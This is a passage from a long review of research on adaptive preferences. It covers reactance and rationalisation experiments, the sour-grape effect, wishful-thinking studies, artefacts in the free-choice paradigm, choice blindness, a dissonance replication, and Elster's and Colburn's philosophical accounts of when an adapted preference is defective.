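These results fit EMA in one respect. EMA's agents cope only with emotions above a certain strength, and people in both experiments adjusted their ratings only when the outcome mattered to them. But nobody's vote or money depended on their answers. A Democrat who rates a Gore presidency one point lower on a nine-point scale will probably still vote for him.

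Outside the laboratory, people also adjust to changes as they arrive. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, one of them preregistered (the researcher recorded the hypothesis beforehand), of people facing a change they knew was coming. In San Francisco, people rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more once it was in force than while they were expecting it.

### When a closed door makes people want what is behind it

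Shops advertise limited editions and last chances because they expect scarcity to make things more attractive. The theory of *reactance* similarly predicts that when somebody restricts people's freedom, they want the forbidden thing more. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes a well-known 1966 experiment in which people could choose a record as a gift. Those who learned that one record was no longer available to them rated it much more desirable than before.

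Laurin and colleagues thought certainty might determine which reaction people have. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government had definitely decided to lower the limits, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who had read only the expert advice, those facing a certain change supported lower limits more, and those facing a probable change supported them less. Both effects were strongest in students who drove often and absent in those who seldom drove.

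The second experiment measured how much people valued the restricted freedom itself. All 258 participants were Americans who read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and most also read about a ban that was either certain to take effect or still subject to a vote. The material concerned the United States for half of the participants and India for the rest. Those who read that a US ban was certain rated using a phone while driving as less important to them than did those who read about no ban. Those who read that a US ban might still fail rated phone use as more important, even when failure was very unlikely. Reading about a ban in India had no such effects, so people were not simply inferring from the ban how dangerous phones are.

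This would explain why the fox disparages grapes he will never reach, while a shopper fights over the last television in the sale. But it can't be the whole explanation. Kay and colleagues' students came to view a large fee increase more favourably even though it was only 80 per cent likely. On Laurin and colleagues' account, the remaining 20 per cent should have kept them hostile. Perhaps people resist only when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they already use. Laurin and colleagues also expect some restrictions to provoke resistance however certain they are, such as a government's announcement that it will arrange all marriages from now on.

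None of EMA's twelve strategies raises the utility of a threatened goal, so the program cannot represent reactance, in which people want an option more because it is threatened. Someone inferring desires from behaviour could err in either direction, because a person who has just lost an option may seem to want it more or less than they did before.

### A mistaken forecast

Ratings don't show whether people's desire has changed or only what they say about it. One way to find out is to give them the thing they have been disparaging and see how much they like it.

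*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and then received false feedback. *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the team's article in Scientific American, explains that half heard they were in the bottom 20 per cent and half that they were in the top 20 per cent. All of them then forecast, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be if they scored in the top 10 per cent on the real test.

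People who had apparently done badly on the practice test expected less happiness from success on the real one. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or their prospects in life. Then everyone received a top score on the real test, and the two groups were equally happy. Those with the poor practice result were much happier than they had forecast. The researchers found what they call the sour-grape effect in both countries, in the laboratory, in the field and online, and in two preregistered replications within the series. In the last experiment, the effect also applied to pride and gratitude.

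Failure did not make success any less pleasing to these people, as it should have if it had really reduced how much they wanted to do well. It seems instead to have changed their belief about how success would feel. EMA cannot easily represent this, because its agents have a utility for each outcome but no separate belief about that utility. Yongsatianchot and Marsella's hurricane model comes closer, since its agents can be unsure how much an outcome matters to them.

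The desire may still have faded after the practice round and revived when the good news came, much as the Battleship players grew keener when they started to win. Success also surprised people more if they had expected to fail, and surprise can add to pleasure. If they valued the result less but enjoyed the surprise more, the two effects could have cancelled out. A mistaken forecast is the simpler explanation because it doesn't need two effects of the same size, but equal happiness afterwards can't prove that the desire was there all along.

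People with high achievement motivation were the main exception to the sour-grape effect, and correctly predicted that a big improvement would make them happy. In the Battleship study, however, the keenest players seemed to lose the most enthusiasm for winning. The first study measured a general drive to achieve, while the Battleship study measured how much people valued winning a particular game, and regression to the mean may explain some of the Battleship result. Still, the two studies don't consistently show whether caring a lot protects people from sour grapes or makes them more prone to it.

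A mistaken forecast can affect behaviour as much as a lost desire can. Someone who underestimates how good success would feel has less reason to try again, and without trying they won't discover the mistake. The experiments corrected it only because the researchers gave participants a success they had not earned.

People's choices after a failure are also ambiguous evidence of what they want. In *Goal Missed, Self Hit*, Höpfner and Keith (2021) asked 185 volunteers to solve at least seven out of ten intelligence-test problems, then told some of them, regardless of their answers, that they had failed. Those people reported lower mood, self-esteem and motivation than people told they had succeeded. A second experiment, with 86 people, added a choice of task as a behavioural measure of motivation. But a person who picks an easy task after failing a hard one may have lost confidence rather than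 ambition, and a loss of confidence would also explain the lower self-esteem.

### Beliefs with money at stake

Beliefs can be checked against the facts, so experimenters can pay people to report them accurately. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, which reports five preregistered experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants in Amsterdam wore an electrode on one wrist. In each trial, they saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether the stripes tilted left or right. If the stripes had tilted in the direction linked to shocks for that trial, the participant had a one in three chance of a painful shock within the next eight seconds. The participant's answer affected only the chance of winning a prize for accuracy, not the chance of a shock, so it was best to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

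But a person who wants to feel less anxious has a reason to believe that the stripes tilted the safe way. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns. They kept changing which direction was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce this difference. In later experiments the threat was a loss of money, and some tasks required participants to combine several patches or to say what colour most of 100 dots were.

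| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | One striped patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | One striped patch | Losing money | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Eight striped patches in a row | Losing money | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Red and blue dots | Losing money | 8.5 |
| 5, loss version | 300 | One striped patch | Losing money | About 14 |
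| 5, gain version | 300 | One striped patch | Missing a gain | About −5 |

In the first four experiments, people were right about safe patterns 78 per cent of the time and about dangerous ones 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would have made them right half the time, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. The effect was larger when the patterns were harder to make out. In the shock experiment, the effect was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns and too small to distinguish from zero for the easier ones.

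Experiment 5 compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a particular pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time it did. Both could expect to end up with £8. People showed wishful thinking about losses but were slightly pessimistic about gains. This may explain why earlier laboratory studies, nearly all of them about gains, had found so little wishful thinking.

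Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost. In their mathematical model, the amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the shock would be, q is its probability after a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating it. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of believing something other than what one saw. This effort is greater when the pattern is clear. A larger prize should therefore reduce wishful thinking, and a worse threat should increase it. If λ is 5, raising the prize from 1 to 20 should cut wishful thinking by almost two thirds.

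The prediction about clarity was right, but the other two were wrong. In Experiment 2 the researchers raised the accuracy prize from 10 pence to £8, and wishful thinking rose only from 16.6 to 17.0 points. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly change their accuracy. Participants offered the larger prize took longer to answer and said they were concentrating harder, but the extra effort couldn't help them see more because the patch had already vanished.

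In the dot task people could count the dots, which stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds. A larger prize reduced wishful thinking among people who said they sometimes counted, and the few who always counted showed very little of it. This evidence is weaker than the rest because people chose whether to count, and those who did may differ from the others in other ways. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that self-deception may be nearly automatic, taking no effort up to a limit set by the evidence and being impossible beyond it.

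In the hurricane model, people distort a belief only if the comfort outweighs a penalty. The experiments support the model's assumption that strong evidence limits wishful thinking, but they don't support the idea that people adjust how much they distort a belief as the penalty changes.

The results also suggest why EMA's prediction failed in Battleship. A player with three of four ships sunk has about the clearest evidence the game can give, whereas a striped patch that flashes for a seventh of a second is easy to interpret hopefully. It is harder to explain why Battleship players overrated their chances when they were winning, since people in Experiment 5 were pessimistic about gains. The pessimists may have been hedging. If they answered "no gain" and were right, the accuracy prize would console them for not winning the 50 pence. People who described themselves as fond of risk showed little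 of this pessimism.

These experiments are the strongest evidence in the work on coping that a threat changes what people believe and not just what they say. Mistakes cost participants money. In the first experiment, participants also reported their confidence under a payment rule that made honest reporting the most profitable choice, and their confidence shifted by about as much as their answers did. But the beliefs were about the tilt of some stripes and had to last only a few seconds. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect varied greatly with the setting and is unlikely to predict what happens in any particular application.

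### Looking away

Evidence limits wishful thinking, so a person who wants to stay hopeful has a reason to avoid it. Huntington's disease is an inherited, fatal brain disorder, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of having the gene. A genetic test can show whether they have it years before any symptoms. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), who found that people at risk tended to be optimistic about their chances before testing but reluctant to take the test, especially if their objective risk was lower.

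This is a real choice with very high stakes, which laboratory studies of stripes or Battleship can't offer, but it is weaker evidence in other respects. Nobody randomly assigned people to feel more or less afraid, so, as Engelmann and colleagues point out, we can't be sure that their optimism was wishful or that they avoided the test to avoid anxiety. They also had practical reasons to decline, since doctors at the time had no treatment that could slow the disease.

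Whatever the reason, declining the genetic test is weak evidence of how much someone wants to be healthy. A person who did not care whether they had the gene would have no reason to dread the result. An observer who treats every refusal of free information as a lack of interest would therefore misjudge the people who care most.

Wishful thinking and looking away may suit different circumstances. *Evaluating a General Model of Emotional Appraisal and Coping* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) compared EMA with a clinical questionnaire that asks people to imagine a stressful situation and say how they would respond as it developed. According to the questionnaire's norms, healthy adults suppress information about a threat more when the threat is less ambiguous. If so, people may bend their beliefs while the evidence is vague and turn their attention elsewhere once it is clear, though the questionnaire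 covers only imagined situations.

### Giving up can help

Coping can be a sensible response when a goal really is out of reach, though so far it has appeared mainly as a source of error. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues distinguish *goal disengagement*, letting go of an unattainable goal, from *goal reengagement*, taking up a new one. Both are broader than EMA's resignation, because letting go here means accepting the loss as well as ceasing to try.

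Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath combined the results of more than 30 samples, totalling 7,241 people. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, give the average correlations with well-being as 0.08 for disengagement, the ability to let go of goals, and 0.19 for reengagement, the ability to find new ones. Both are small, with disengagement accounting for less than 1 per cent of the differences in well-being and reengagement for less than 4 per cent. A separate meta-analysis of 28,145 people found a much larger correlation, 0.32, between well-being and accommodative coping, a general readiness to adjust one's preferences and goals to circumstances.

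Riddell and colleagues' review is the most comprehensive, with 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. They too found links between adjusting goals and well-being, but they rate the quality of the evidence overall as low to moderate. Results varied widely between studies, and journals may have been less likely to publish null results. Most studies also measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether letting go of goals makes people happier or whether happier people let go more easily. Haase and colleagues (2021) cite longitudinal and intervention studies with similar results, which are better able to show which causes which.

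Most of this research relies on a questionnaire about how easily people give up goals in general, so it does not show what happened to any particular desire. According to Riddell and colleagues, theorists in the field expect people to suffer if they stop pursuing a goal but remain attached to it. In the EMA model, resignation leaves Maria in that state but makes her feel better.

The stronger link with reengagement suggests that it matters what people give up a goal *for*. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of this research, links disengagement to fewer negative feelings and a better quality of life, and reengagement to more positive feelings as well. Having an alternative can also make it easier to quit. In an experiment described in the review, Aspinwall and Richter gave people anagrams that had no solution. Optimistic people with a strong sense of mastery abandoned them sooner than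 others did if there was another task they could do instead, so their early quitting was not a sign of pessimism.

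## Does choosing change preferences, or only reveal them?

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody else decided which options people would lose or were likely to lose. But people also close off options by choosing. Someone who accepts a job in Lisbon turns down one in Oslo, and may then come to think better of Lisbon and worse of Oslo. If choosing regularly has this effect, it is harder to infer desires from choices, because each choice may change the desire that researchers are trying to measure.

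### Brehm's experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm devised the standard test of this idea in 1956. In his *free-choice paradigm*, people rate or rank a set of items, such as art prints or household appliances. They then choose between two items they rated about the same, and rate the whole set again. Usually the chosen item rises and the rejected one falls. Researchers add the rise to the fall and call the total *spread*. Over the next five decades, they reported spread in healthy adults, people with amnesia, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

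The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict with one another or with what they have done. Someone who took the Lisbon job knows its drawbacks and the attractions of the Oslo job, and both conflict with the choice. They can relieve the discomfort by wanting Lisbon more and Oslo less. This would be emotion-focused coping, prompted by the person's own decision rather than a threat.

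### How fixed preferences can seem to change

Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's method produces spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's true liking for two prints is 7 and 5 out of 10. Ratings are noisy, and she happens to give both prints a 6, so the experimenter asks her to choose between them. She will probably take the one she prefers. When she rates them again, the noise is as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, so on average her ratings return to 7 and 5.

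| | True liking | First rating | Second rating, on average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print she probably chooses | 7 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Print she probably rejects | 5 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The researcher records a spread of 2 points. If she had chosen the other print by mistake, the expected spread would have been −2. If she picks the print she prefers 80 per cent of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points, although her preferences have not changed.

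Chen and Risen proved that positive spread will appear even if preferences don't change, provided that people's ratings and choices both partly reflect their preferences and the ratings are imperfect. The simplest case is two items, A and B, that everyone rates equally at first. If preferences are fixed and the noise in the ratings is unbiased, the later ratings of A and B should be equal on average across the group. But the people who choose A tend to be those who liked it more all along, so they will tend to rate it higher the second time. Those who choose B will tend to rate B higher. The researcher counts both differences as positive spread because the chosen item has gained on the rejected one.

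Brehm's approach included a control group who rated everything twice without choosing, but this did not solve the problem. About a quarter of people choose the item they had rated lower, and researchers often dropped them from the analysis. They could not identify and drop the people in the control group who would have done the same, because that group never chose. The people left in the choice group therefore had stronger preferences for the higher-rated item than the control group did, even before they chose.

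The same mistake affected a 2007 study of children and monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. Children took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers compared this with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting a sticker had made children like it less. But a child who picks sticker A over sticker B has probably ranked the three ABC, ACB or CAB, and the third sticker, C, beats B in two of those orders. Children whose preferences never changed should therefore take B only about a third of the time.

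Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed the problem by simulation. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences among 80 items, added random noise to their ratings and choices, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. Spread appeared after choices between items with equal ratings, but hardly at all after easy choices between a liked item and a disliked one. Dissonance researchers had treated this contrast as support for their theory, since an easy choice should cause little discomfort. But researchers also learn less from an easy choice, because the first ratings already show which item the person prefers.

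In the simulations, spread was greater when choices were less random. This makes some apparent evidence for dissonance hard to interpret. If people show more spread after an important choice, they may have felt more discomfort, or they may have chosen more carefully.

### What remains after correcting the artefact

Chen and Risen's own solution was to vary when people chose. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half made it afterwards. Those who chose before the second ranking showed a spread of 2.20 places. Those who chose afterwards showed a spread of 1.75, even though they did both rankings without knowing that a choice was coming. The difference was not statistically significant.

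The choice may have been too trivial to cause dissonance, since students made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen promised 100 students the print they chose. Spread was 1.94 places for students who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06). These figures suggest that about half the spread was an artefact and half a real effect of choosing, but the evidence for a real effect was marginal.

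Another solution is to make people choose blindly, so that their choices can't reflect what they already like. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment in which Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would appear on a screen for two milliseconds, and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed meaningless strings of letters. People still raised their ratings of the destination they thought they had chosen, but their ratings did not change when a computer chose for them. One objection is that people are hardly making a choice when they pick between two things they can't see.

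Some attempts to fix the problem have reintroduced it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2012) avoided direct choices between two equally rated items by pairing one with something better, so that people would probably reject it, and the other with something worse, so that people would probably choose it. But they then excluded cases in which people chose unexpectedly, which again sorted items by people's existing preferences. When they included every case, they still found a change in preferences.

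The corrected studies point to a real effect, though smaller than the 0.61 standard deviations estimated in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. Izuma and Murayama pooled the four suitable studies they could find and estimated 0.26. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence of publication bias.

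Choosing seems to change preferences, but the standard experiment uses items that people already liked about equally. A small change in preference can determine which of the two a person picks next time, but it gives little reason to expect that someone who turned down a job they badly wanted will soon stop wanting it.

### A test with real money

Even a small effect would trouble economists who predict people's later choices from their earlier ones. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether merely choosing something makes people more likely to choose it again when money is at stake. Their preregistered experiment used lotteries so that participants knew exactly what each option offered.

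Each participant first made eight choices between a target lottery and a variant that was plainly better or worse, for example because its top prize was 20 pence higher or lower. Alós-Ferrer and Granic randomly decided which kind of variant each person saw, so they could control whether that person chose or rejected the targets without deceiving anyone. Participants then made eight choices between the same targets and new lotteries, in which the target offered a larger top prize and the alternative a better consolation prize. One of the 16 choices counted for real money.

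The analysis included 586 people who had always taken the plainly better lottery in the first stage. Those who had chosen the targets later chose them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The sample was slightly smaller than planned for detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but it would almost certainly have revealed one of 0.4.

This is good evidence that people do not come to like whatever they happen to choose. It is weaker evidence about difficult choices. Nobody has to give up anything attractive to take an extra 20 pence, so dissonance theory would not predict much change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic make the same distinction and leave open how to test choices that involve a real sacrifice.

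### Liking a face one did not choose

Researchers can also separate choosing from existing preferences by misleading people about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter handed over the photograph and, for some pairs, asked for an explanation. In three of these pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*.

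Participants later saw all the pairs again, this time without any swaps. They repeated their original choice in 93 per cent of the pairs that had not been swapped before, but in only 57 per cent of those that had. The experimenters had decided at random which pairs to swap, so noise in people's first choices can't explain the difference. When people had not noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice only 44 per cent of the time. That figure is harder to interpret, because people may be less likely to notice a swap when their preference is weak.

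In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues tested whether looking at a face for longer was enough to make people prefer it. They gave some participants the rejected photograph to study for ten seconds without pretending it was the one they had chosen. These people repeated their original choice 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent after a swap. The difference was only just significant, and the test treated each choice as independent even though each person made several. The evidence against the looking-time explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence that swapping changes later choices.

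Johansson and colleagues doubt that dissonance was responsible. In another of their studies, people's pupils dilated when they detected a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that those who missed it felt no conflict. The researchers favour *self-perception theory*, the idea that people partly infer what they like from what they have done, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo and concludes that she must like it, forgetting that she bought it on special offer.

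Self-perception could also explain why the faces and the lotteries gave such different results. Someone who thinks they picked a face has some reason to conclude that they find it attractive, but someone who took a lottery because it paid 20 pence more can infer only that they prefer more money.

The swaps did more to raise people's opinion of the face they thought they had chosen than to lower their opinion of the other one. In the final ratings, originally rejected faces scored 5.2 out of 10 if they had been swapped and 4.6 if not, while originally chosen faces scored about the same either way. Sharot and colleagues' participants likewise rated the holiday destination they believed they had chosen more highly, but did not rate the other one lower.

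### Is dissonance the cause?

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, offer another explanation that does not involve discomfort. They suggest that people start with a rough idea of how much they like each option and refine it when they have to compare two that seem equally good. On this view, preferences change while people are deciding, which helps them choose.

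Lee and Holyoak had 178 people rate 100 snacks, choose between 50 pairs and rate the snacks again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks on sliders while choosing. By the time they confirmed a choice, the chosen snack had already gained an average of 4.0 points on the rejected one in one group and 6.5 in the other, on a 100-point scale. By the final ratings, the gain had shrunk to about 2 points in both groups. People also tended to decide faster and more confidently on pairs whose ratings moved further apart during the choice.

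Lee and Holyoak used simulations to check that noise alone could not explain their results. But they acknowledge that people might have decided silently and then moved the sliders to match, and they do not rule out some further change after a choice.

Their evidence that the changes partly fade is less secure. Snacks that gained more during the choice tended to lose more afterwards, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.43 in the two groups. But both changes are calculated from the same middle rating. If that rating happens to be too high, the snack will seem to gain value and then lose it. Even if preferences stayed fixed, equal and independent noise in the three ratings would produce a correlation of about −0.5. In the group with the larger gain, the slider ratings also determined which snack counted as chosen, so a snack could count as chosen because of a chance error in its favour.

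*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) also casts doubt on dissonance theory. The researchers recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They used *induced compliance*, in which people write an essay arguing for a position they oppose, rather than Brehm's method. In most laboratories, that position was higher tuition fees. Experimenters reminded some students that writing the essay was up to them, and simply told others to write it. According to dissonance theory, students who feel free to refuse should change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

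Students who had been free to refuse did not support the policy more than those who had been told to write. Their average ratings were 2.60 and 2.66 out of 9, respectively. The standardised difference was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The 1983 experiment on which the team based their study had found an effect of 2.40 with only 30 participants.

Students who argued for the policy ended up less opposed to it than students who wrote about something neutral. Dissonance could explain this, but the students could also have been persuaded by the arguments they had just thought of.

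Defenders of the theory object that students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, and so may have experienced dissonance too. These students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, compared with 6.50 in the high-choice group. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies interpreted as support for dissonance had reported even higher figures for their low-choice groups. They agree that their experiment does not disprove the theory, since it tested only one method. The corrected free-choice studies remain good evidence that choosing changes preferences, but they do not show that people change their preferences to relieve discomfort.

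### Noise that looks like coping

The problem with Brehm's method can also arise when people give up a goal after a setback. Suppose 100 applicants all rate a job at 8 out of 10, but half of them really value it at 9 and half at 7. After the employer turns them all down, 20 per cent of the keener half and 60 per cent of the less keen half stop applying for similar jobs. The 40 people who stop value the job at 7.5 on average, so their next ratings will tend to be half a point lower than their first. They will seem to have coped by wanting the job less, although their desires have not changed. The 60 who keep applying value it at about 8.3 on average, so they will seem to have grown slightly keener.

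Anyone who claims to detect coping therefore needs to know how much the measurements would have changed without it. The Battleship researchers could find this out because they decided who would lose. Nobody can do the same with people's jobs or health, but researchers can adapt Chen and Risen's design by measuring desire twice before the setback. In the example, the applicants who later gave up would already average 7.5 on the second rating, before the employer rejected anyone. Only a further fall after the rejection would be evidence that they had come to want the job less.

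## When is an adapted preference defective?

If researchers had measured the job applicants' desires twice before the employer turned them down, and had found a real fall afterwards, they would have shown that the applicants had adapted, but not that anything had gone wrong. Many adults once wanted to be astronauts or footballers and stopped partly because they found out they couldn't be, and hardly anyone thinks they should have kept wanting it. Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences try to explain how these harmless adjustments differ from the fox's.

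They also disagree about what kind of defect to look for. An adapted preference might be irrational, it might not be the person's own and so not autonomous, or satisfying it might do the person little good. In *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, Costella argues that most scholars fail to separate these defects. They assume that a preference can be rational only if it is autonomous, and Costella thinks this is because they confuse an adaptive preference's rationality with its contribution to well-being.

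### The fox and the fence

Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against utilitarianism, here the view that a society should choose whatever best satisfies its members' wants. On this view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never get them. If the owner of the grapes cites the fox's opinion as a reason to keep him out, the owner is relying on an opinion that the exclusion itself produced.

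An example with invented numbers shows the circularity. A landowner has one bunch of grapes to give away. A fox would value it at 10 and a badger at 4, but either animal stops caring about grapes once it believes it can't have them. If the landowner surveys them first, the fox should get the bunch. If he fences out the fox and then surveys them, the fox reports 0 and the badger 4, so the badger should get it. Fencing out the badger instead would favour the fox, so the landowner can determine the survey's answer by choosing which animal to fence out.

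Elster developed the argument in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In a preface to a later edition, the philosopher Richard Holton draws out two objections to utilitarianism. First, if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so utilitarianism would give no grounds for choosing between policies. Second, it seems wrong to say that satisfying an adapted preference is good enough, because the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

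The argument shows only that the fox's indifference is no reason for the fence. It does not show that he should have the grapes, since the badger may be starving, or that anyone should press grapes on him once he no longer wants them. The argument does not depend on how he lost his desire. Even if he had studied the Stoics and trained himself not to care about grapes he couldn't have, the landowner could not use his indifference to justify the fence. So whether a preference can justify a restriction is a separate question from whether the person who holds it has made a mistake.

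### A false belief or a lost appetite

Aesop's fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. Holton points out that this makes the fable a slightly inaccurate illustration of Elster's problem. The fox could instead have stopped wanting the grapes, or even come to want not to eat them. He would then have had no false belief, and his desires would have matched what he could get.

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, make the same distinction more generally. Sometimes people's preferences change because they learn something about the world, and sometimes what they want changes fundamentally, without new information about something they already wanted. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, makes finer distinctions. In the most restrictive model, only a person's information can change. A more permissive model also lets prior beliefs change, and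 the most permissive lets basic desires change as well.

The fox might leave the vine because a crow who has tasted the grapes tells him they are unripe, which is new information. He might also leave because he starts to assume, without evidence, that grapes on high vines are usually sour, or because he loses his taste for grapes. Bradley examines Becker's thesis that economists can explain behaviour in general by assuming that people's tastes are fixed and universal. An economist who accepted this thesis would have to explain the fox's leaving by his beliefs or circumstances, and could not say that he had lost his taste for grapes.

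The difference matters because beliefs should be supported by evidence, and the fox's opinion of the grapes is not, just as Maria's wishful thinking in EMA is not. The height of a vine is no evidence of how its fruit tastes. It is much less clear what could be wrong with a lost appetite or with Maria's weaker desire to win, since no evidence could correct either one.

### Behind the fox's back

Elster judges desires by a standard of their own, autonomy, which is "for desires what judgment is for belief", in a phrase that Colburn quotes. The fox's new preference is not autonomous because he had no part in making it. A blind causal mechanism, which Elster calls a *drive*, has worked "behind his back" to bring his desires into line with what he can get.

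Elster contrasts sour grapes with *character planning*, in which people recognise that their options are limited and deliberately shape their desires to fit. Holton's examples are Stoics and Buddhists who want to have only desires that the world can satisfy. Elster thinks character planning is good for autonomy, or at least not bad for it in the way that the fox's adaptation is. He also says that sour grapes tends to change desires more than the situation requires, and usually works by lowering people's opinion of what is out of reach, whereas character planning can stop at the right point and usually works by raising their opinion of what is within reach.

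Even so, people can't plan their characters at will. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster admits he was too enthusiastic about such planning in earlier work. Some states can't be reached by aiming at them. Stendhal wanted to be natural, but nobody becomes natural by trying, and most insomniacs make things worse by trying to sleep. A person who tries hard to forget a lost career may have the same trouble.

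Character planning may also leave a person no freer. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans all universities that teach medicine. He then comes to prefer farming. Costella says most political philosophers would consider Bob less free than before, even though he can now do the job he likes best. Some hold that consciously adapting to such limits is a kind of liberation, but most writers on freedom reject this view because it risks disguising oppression.

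### Three readings of the contrast

In both character planning and sour grapes, a person's preferences change because of what they believe they can't have. If only one of them is a defect, there has to be a clear difference between them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts of that difference in Elster's text and argues that none of them works.

Elster calls the formation of adaptive preferences a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with planned changes, which people make through conscious strategies. But a decision to reshape one's desires also has causes and effects. Unless Elster thinks planning frees people from physical determinism, which he never argues, causation can't distinguish adaptive preference formation from planned changes.

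Colburn argues against distinguishing planning from defective adaptation by whether people know what they are doing, because most preferences form unconsciously. People don't deliberately make themselves hungry before dinner or sleepy at bedtime, and a standard of autonomy that counted wanting dinner as defective would be far too strict.

Elster also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while *meta-preferences* shape planned ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. This fits Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin's influential theory that autonomous people can reflect on their ordinary desires and accept or change them in light of higher-order ones.

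Colburn's objection uses an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If this wish leads her to stop minding the dishes, a meta-preference has shaped an ordinary preference, so on this reading she has planned her character. But she may want to be obedient only because her society offers so little to independent women, in which case the meta-preference itself looks like sour grapes. She may also have suppressed her reluctance without noticing. In Colburn's converse example, a person who is always hungry deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food in order to eat more of it. One ordinary desire has shaped another, yet this is plainly character planning.

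### Colburn's test of covert influence

Colburn thinks each reading is partly true, and that Elster lacked the account of autonomy needed to show this. Elster treated autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning what is left once we remove the desires that bad mechanisms produce. This is circular, because we must know what autonomy is before we can say which mechanisms are bad for it.

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for themselves, people must be disposed to judge, if they reflected, that what they pursue is valuable (*endorsement*), and their reflection must be free of influences that would stop the decision from being theirs (*independence*). A scientist who has never consciously weighed curing cancer against a career as a pianist can still meet both conditions, as long as she would stand by her choice if asked.

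*Covert influence* violates independence. An influence is covert if it can explain what a person wants only while it stays hidden from them. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. Someone who learns about the frames may still want ice cream, but they can no longer want it simply because of the frames. Either they find another reason, such as liking ice cream, or they come to see the desire as a craving that somebody planted in them. By contrast, people who learn how an empty stomach makes them hungry stay hungry for the same reason.

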